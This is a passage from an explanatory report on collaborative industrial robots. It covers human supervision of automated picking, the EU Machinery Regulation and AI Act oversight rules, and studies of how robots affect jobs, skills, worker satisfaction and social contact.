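| Robots per person | Share of time the person is busy | Wait before the person responds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 84% | 42 seconds |

With 20 robots, the person is less idle but has little time to think about an unusual case. The company saves wages but loses some robot time, so it will probably choose the number of robots per person that costs least overall, which may not be the number that leads to the best decisions. If the robots improved so that only one pick in a thousand failed, the company could give the same person many more robots.

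These workers still do not oversee everything the robot does, because they decide only the cases it flags as difficult and may never learn about the others. If it picks the wrong bottle of shampoo with high confidence, it does not call a worker. Someone would have to find the mistake by weighing or scanning the parcel, or hear about it from the customer.

Remote staff can also have narrow authority. Being allowed to choose a robot's grip does not mean they may take the robot out of service when it starts damaging boxes. A company that wanted real supervision would let them do this, and would show them a sample of apparently successful picks as well as the failures. Otherwise their job is closer to clearing faults through a screen than to supervising.

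### What European law requires

Two European laws deal with parts of this problem, though neither requires every cobot to have a human supervisor. The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, mainly covers how manufacturers design and build machines. According to the European Parliament's summary, it also applies to partly completed machinery. It therefore clearly covers an ordinary cobot, both as a robot arm sold by itself and as part of the finished installation that an integrator builds around it.

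Under the regulation, manufacturers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account ergonomic principles such as "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and avoiding a work rate that the machine determines. The regulation also treats an emergency stop only as a backup to other safety measures. A manufacturer therefore cannot build a dangerous machine and rely on a worker to watch it and press the stop button. This agrees with Bainbridge's argument, and it makes safety depend mostly on functions that act without the worker.

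The regulation also requires a stop control at each workstation. The worker can therefore physically halt the arm, but a manager may still complain about the lost output.

The regulation sets further requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which can change how they act as they learn. They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. Where relevant, they must communicate to operators what they are going to do and why. This information would be helpful on any cobot, but the regulation does not require it for an arm that repeats a fixed program.

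The rules for mobile machines come closest to describing a supervisor. CEMA, which represents European makers of farm machinery, explains in *The new machinery regulation is published* that autonomous mobile machines can have a supervisory function. The machine sends information and alerts to a person who can stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. A driverless tractor is one example. The typical cobot is an arm bolted to a bench, so these rules do not cover it.

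#### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is much more explicit about supervision. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They should also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on automatic systems, the complacency found at the Dutch companies.

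Article 14, however, will not apply directly to AI in machinery. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act and moved machinery to a list of products governed mainly by their own legislation. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the part of the AI Act containing Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

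Even then, the new requirements will probably cover only AI that affects safety. The amended AI Act defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people or property. The body-recognition system that Bricher and Müller tested would clearly qualify. A camera that only locates gaskets usually would not, provided separate safety functions protect the worker if the camera locates one incorrectly.

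| Installation | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | AI oversight rules |
|---|---|---|
| Arm on a fixed program with conventional safety functions | Applies | None, because it contains no AI |
| Arm with an AI camera that only finds parts | Applies | Probably none, if a camera error cannot endanger anyone |
| Arm with AI that decides how fast it may move near a person | Applies, with compulsory outside assessment if the AI counts as self-evolving | Requirements matching Article 14 due by 2 August 2028 |

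Manufacturers may need the time they have before the deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk AI. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The amendment leaves a gap in employers' duties. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Commission does not have to carry this article over into the machinery rules. Other EU law obliges employers to train workers to use their equipment safely, but that does not include catching a badly seated screw. Article 26 could still apply to some AI around a cobot, such as software that monitors and evaluates how quickly the gasket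 worker performs. The rules for such high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027. A factory could then be legally required to appoint a competent overseer for the monitoring software but not for the cobot itself.

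## Effects on jobs, skill and the quality of work

If companies keep people in the process by design, they are likely to plan workers' new tasks before the robot arrives, and the remaining jobs will probably keep some skilled work. If people remain only where full automation is impractical or too expensive, each product is likely to require fewer hours of work, and jobs may get better or worse depending on which tasks the robot leaves. If human-robot partnership is mainly a marketing claim, companies are likely to promise whatever costs them least, and managers will probably say workers are happier than the workers themselves report.

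### Jobs lost, hiring avoided and skill removed

A company that promises cobots will assist people, not replace them, can keep that promise in one sense and break it in another. Suppose the pump factory has ten assemblers and buys enough arms for eight people to make the same number of pumps. If it dismisses two people, it has cut jobs. If it waits for two to retire and doesn't replace them, nobody is dismissed, but there are two fewer jobs for new workers. Amazon mostly planned to avoid hiring in this way. If sales grow by a quarter, the factory still needs all ten assemblers, but if they now fill racks instead of assembling pumps, their jobs require less skill.

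The manager could truthfully say "no job losses" in the last two cases. Dismissals appear in personnel records, but finding avoided hiring requires comparing the hours people work now with the hours the same output would have taken before. Neither the records nor that comparison would show lost skill. Margot, the Danish welder whose cobot now makes the welds, would still count as one employee.

### Employment in companies that adopt robots

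The best evidence on employment covers industrial robots of all kinds. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) linked Dutch trade records to tax data on companies and their employees from 2009 to 2020. They counted a company as a robot adopter once it had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots. Only 218 of 46,914 industrial companies qualified, but those 218 employed almost 7% of the workers.

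Compared with similar companies without robots, adopters increased their output by 14.9% and the hours their staff worked by 4.3%. A company that started with 100 people would have needed about 115 to produce that much more without robots, but it had 104. On balance, it cut no jobs and avoided hiring about 11 people. That number may be too high, because robots may have made some of the extra sales possible by lowering costs.

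Some of the losses occurred in other companies. When robot adopters' share of an industry's sales rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much that share typically varies, competitors without robots cut work hours by 6%. Someone may therefore lose work because of a robot at another company, and that loss won't appear in the robot buyer's records or in a robot maker's customer story.

At companies that adopted robots, hourly wages fell by 5.4% for the workers most exposed to them, such as those in routine manual jobs, and rose by 3.4% for everyone else. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, the fall shrank to 1% and the rise to 1.5%, so most of the 5.4% reflects differences between the people who work at different companies. The exposed workers were also less likely to stay employed, which matters more than a 1% pay cut.

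It is hard to tell from such data whether robots cause hiring. A company with many orders may buy robots and hire staff in the same year because of those orders. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, a study of French companies from 1994 to 2013, tried to separate the effect of demand from the effect of automation. Growing demand raised both robot imports and employment, but exposure to automation that did not depend on the company's own circumstances led to job losses. Customer stories like Trelleborg's, in which a company bought robots and hired people at the same time, are therefore weaker evidence that robots create jobs. The finding is also a reason for some caution about the 4.3% increase in the Netherlands.

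Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, found a more favourable pattern in Portugal by comparing companies before and after unusually large imports of automation equipment. Employment rose in small companies and fell in larger ones. The purchases favoured less-educated manual workers in routine jobs over highly skilled staff such as engineers, which is nearly the opposite of the Dutch result. The two countries have different industries and the studies covered different machines, so treating either result as the general rule would be unwise.

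### What these figures can tell us about cobots

None of these studies isolates cobots, and the Dutch one may count some cobot buyers as companies without robots. Dutch companies have to itemise their trade with other EU countries only if it exceeds €1.2 million a year, so a small workshop that bought one arm from Universal Robots in Denmark, and little else from abroad, would not appear as an adopter. The adopters in the study had roughly 65 robots each, far more than most companies in the cobot research.

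The reasoning about avoided hiring still applies, because an arm that reduces the hours of work in each product lets a growing company hire fewer people, whether or not the arm has force limits. The size of the effect may be very different, and a cobot that frees only a few seconds per cycle may not change employment. Portugal's small companies are probably more like the typical cobot buyer than the large Dutch adopters are, which is mildly encouraging.

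Cobots reduced the number of people on an assembly task at a large Danish manufacturer. *Robots as a Place for Socializing* (Cheon, Schneiders and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company replaced a 60-metre manual line with a compact cell containing two cobots. The line had needed four people. The cell started with three on each shift, and the company planned to reduce this to two and move the others to more valuable work elsewhere. If the old line also ran on three shifts, the total would fall from 12 people to six under this plan.

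The company had been investing in automation since 2009 to keep production in Denmark rather than move it to a lower-wage country. The cobots saved six jobs if the company would otherwise have moved the work abroad, but removed six if it would have kept the manual line. A promise to "assist, not replace" does not specify which alternative the company is comparing the cobots with.

### The welders who helped to improve a robot

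At a British aerospace company, welders helped develop the robot that took over their task. Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb (2015) used the project as a case study in *Identifying the key organisational human factors for introducing human-robot collaboration in industry*, and Charalambous (2014) describes it more fully in a doctoral thesis. The welders worked on a component with an awkward shape and varying thickness, which the company then tested for leaks. A growing number of parts needed rework, so the company bought a robot to make the welds more consistent. Because this was a fixed industrial robot, not a light cobot, the case is more useful for understanding how a skill passes to a machine than how people work beside a cobot.

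Charalambous interviewed 12 people before the robot was fully in operation, including operators, engineers, managers and union personnel. The company had sent some welders to the integrator's site to run the robot before delivery. They noticed where it left out parts of the manual method and suggested improvements. One interviewee thought that many later modifications would have been unnecessary if the operators had joined the project at the start. In the earlier *Human-Automation Collaboration in Manufacturing*, Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb (2013) list an integrator's poor understanding of a complex manual process as one of the main obstacles to automating it, and here the welders had the knowledge that the integrator lacked.

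They also helped win over their colleagues by bringing back stories, photos and videos of what the robot could do. One interviewee believed that workers on the shop floor would otherwise have been much more sceptical of it.

The company explained the robot's benefits better than its consequences. One interviewee was not convinced that all the welders knew how it would affect their area, or "how that group is going to be shaped". Another, evidently from the union, had asked for meetings about the changes, got none, and eventually emailed management that it had to consult the union "or we are not going on".

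In 2021 Sarah Fletcher, a co-author, had the impression that the company had made no welders redundant and had never planned to. There is no particular reason to doubt this, so the worst version of Sorell's double harm, in which misled workers lose their jobs, probably did not happen. But an impression several years later is weaker evidence than a staffing record. It also covers only dismissals, so the company may still have hired fewer welders afterwards.

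It is also unclear whether the welders still weld. Some colleagues were working in a manual cell at the time of the interviews and may have kept their skill on other parts. The company expected operators to take more control of the robot, especially at night when no engineers were there, and to report faults they could not fix. That could become a skilled job. One interviewee warned against managers just telling people "you put the parts in, you shut the door, press the button", and thought operators with a job like that would fold their arms when something went wrong.

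Even the better version of the new job has the problem Bainbridge described, that skills fade when people don't use them. If nobody in the next generation welds by hand, the company will need another way to teach people to diagnose a robot's bad weld.

### Who says that workers are satisfied

Employers tend to report that cobots make their staff happier. The Danish Technological Institute's *Cobots can create job satisfaction* describes a study, conducted with two universities and an industry foundation, in which companies with cobots said their employees had become more satisfied. The companies also found it easier to attract skilled workers. A technical manager at BM Silo, one of the companies, said cobots appealed to talented apprentices.

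The finding about recruitment is probably more reliable, since employers know more about who applies for their jobs than about how their staff feel. The institute also runs a laboratory that helps companies develop cobot installations, so it has some interest in reporting good results, although the same article openly discusses safety problems.

Industrial News reports that in Universal Robots' 2025 survey, 84% of employees had a positive attitude to robots and only 3% of respondents reported resistance. But Hannover Messe describes the roughly 2,200 people surveyed as industry executives. If that is correct, the survey did not measure the views of shop-floor workers, though the 84% may be a fair account of what managers think.

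Workers' own answers are better evidence, and many of them are positive. Wolffgramm and colleagues interviewed Dutch operators, most of whom reported only improvements to their jobs. Novelty alone is unlikely to explain this, because their companies had been using cobots for some time. However, the researchers could interview only people who still worked with a cobot, so they missed anyone who had left because of one or whose company had stopped using them.

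Workers can also like a robot that does not improve their jobs. For *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, Sauppé and Mutlu interviewed 17 people at three American companies that had owned a Baxter for four to eight months. Only three were operators, but they spoke warmly of the robot. Colleagues called it one operator's "son", and one company dressed it in a wig and a jester's hat. Another operator said that looking after it felt like babysitting grandchildren.

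The operators were fond of Baxter, but it gave them extra work. They had their own tasks and often could not watch it, so they learned to listen for the sounds it made when something was wrong. One sometimes wanted somebody to keep an eye on it during a toilet break. The operators could reset the robot, but the maintenance staff learned to program it. Although Baxter was sold as a co-worker, the operators wished that it could make small talk, and one preferred human colleagues partly because "I need somebody to talk to".

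### Contact with colleagues

A new machine can change who works near whom, and this may affect people more than the machine itself does. Charalambous recounts Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study of coal mining. After their employer introduced mechanical cutting, miners who had dug coal in teams worked spread out along a conveyor belt. The work was physically easier, but the miners were more distressed and less productive.

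At the Danish manufacturer, by contrast, operators had more contact with each other after the cobots arrived. Cobots have a short reach, so the company replaced its long line with a compact cell in which people stood a few metres apart. Cheon and colleagues interviewed six operators, some of them several times, during the first months. The operators said they talked and laughed together more, even though there were fewer of them. The cobots kept working while people took short pauses, and the unfamiliar machines gave them reasons to ask each other for help. One operator thought three people with cobots were much better than four without robots.

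Some of this benefit came from the layout, and the company could perhaps have moved four people closer together without buying a robot. The planned cut to two people per shift would also make it more important who worked with whom. One operator had already been upset to learn that her preferred colleague was going to the night shift.

The operators gained new knowledge, but had to work out most of it themselves. The company gave them no formal training, and the integrator's technicians were there only during the day. Some evening and night workers temporarily moved to the day shift to learn from colleagues. One operator was proud that the people in the cell knew more about the cobots than the company's own maintenance worker. Another complained that supervisors showed little interest and then asked, after six weeks, why the cell was missing its targets. Without a course or certificate, these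 operators might find it hard to prove their new skill to another employer.

*Unintended Impacts of Collaborative Robots on Social Relations at Work*, by Öborn, Palm and colleagues, draws on interviews with 21 employees and managers at three Swedish workplaces. Robots reduced contact between staff at one of these, an amusement park, where mobile robots carried food from the restaurant kitchens and brought back dirty dishes. Waiting staff no longer had to make those trips, which reduced the physical strain on them but also removed their reason to talk to the kitchen staff. One employee described standing alone in a café for almost ten hours a day.

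Reports from the other two workplaces, a workshop that made hydraulic systems and a university laboratory, were milder. A laboratory worker found the robot some company in a room where people often worked alone. A workshop employee sometimes praised the robot and patted it. The clearest loss of contact therefore came from robots that carried trays, which are quite different from an arm on a factory bench. But a factory could have the same problem if mobile robots carried parts between people who used to meet at the storeroom.

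### What happens to the time a robot saves

The Swedish interviews also suggest that early benefits can fade. When the robots arrived, people gathered to photograph them and enjoyed working out how to use them. Staff in different laboratory departments began talking to each other about the robots. The excitement wore off as the robots became routine, but they still relieved physical strain.

Managers then found other uses for the time saved. The laboratory had bought its robots to reduce strain from opening and sorting samples, and its manager later described the extra capacity as another benefit. At first some employees had more time to help colleagues and to "breathe and talk", but the number of samples kept growing, so there was always something else to do. If a robot cuts the time per sample by 20% and the number of samples rises by 25%, the staff work as long as before and also have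 to keep the robot supplied.

A restaurant employee said that the robot "makes me work faster". The robot was least useful at busy times, when it got stuck among the guests, and staff had to push it back to its starting point. Öborn and colleagues attribute much of the extra pressure to how managers organised the work, not to the robots. That seems right, since the laboratory could have hired more people as its workload grew. But employers often choose not to, and workers deciding whether to welcome a robot should expect this.

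The Danish operators described their cell during its first few months, and people at the Swedish workplaces had also been enthusiastic at the same stage. The operators may stay in closer contact because the compact layout will remain, but they could lose the short pauses that gave them time to talk if the company adds work or removes the third person.

### What would make the promise credible

Workers who help automate their task before asking about their future give up most of their bargaining power. A credible promise about their future would need to be in writing before they start, and it should cover at least four things. The welding case partly met some of these conditions.

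| Term | What the company would commit to | What happened in the welding case |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Telling workers which tasks will go, and when | Managers explained the benefits, but one interviewee doubted that all the welders understood the effect on their area |
| Consent to skill capture | Asking before it transfers a worker's method to a robot, and accepting a refusal | Colleagues said the welders helped willingly, but the union complained about a lack of consultation |
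| Retraining with a defined job | Naming the new job, its pay and the training it requires | Some welders learned to run the robot, but the future shape of their group was unclear |
| A say in the design | Involving workers while changes are still cheap | Welders suggested improvements, but some came after the integrator had built the cell |

Workers' consent to being recorded matters more now that companies such as Toyota plan to use data from their own factories to develop robots for sale, because a robot in another company's plant could use one worker's way of handling a part. An agreement could state what the company may record, whether it may copy or sell the result, and what the worker gets in return. A collective agreement would probably work best, because one worker's refusal achieves little if a colleague consents.

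Promising to retrain workers costs money. The €80,000 cell in the payback example paid for itself in two years when it replaced a whole job. If the company promises the worker a full year's wage during retraining, it saves no wages that year and still pays €5,000 to run the cell. It then has €85,000 to recover at €40,000 a year, so payback takes a little over three years in total. If the worker spends half of the retraining year doing other useful work, payback takes about two and a half years. The cost is substantial but not ruinous, and workers have more reason to trust a promise the company has budgeted for.

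Safety rules don't require such promises. Tomidei, Sick and Guertler point out in *Beyond Pure Technology* (2022) that the standards for cobots concentrate on physical harm. An Australian code of practice also requires businesses to eliminate or minimise psychological risks at work. Months of uncertainty about whether a robot will take someone's job could reasonably count as one of those risks.

There is some evidence that giving workers a say protects them. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, combined German employment records with plant-level data on robot adoption. They found that works councils, which are elected to represent employees at a workplace, reduced the risk that existing workers would leave the company when it automated. This finding covers industrial robots in general, and workers who stay with their employer do not necessarily keep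 a skilled job.

The Transport Workers Union agreements that Fox and Shorey describe protect jobs and pay when employers introduce new technology. They are much firmer than a manager's reassurance, but they have a similar limit, because an employer could respect them and still leave a mechanic with nothing to do except reset a machine. To protect the skill as well, an agreement would have to specify the work the mechanic will do.
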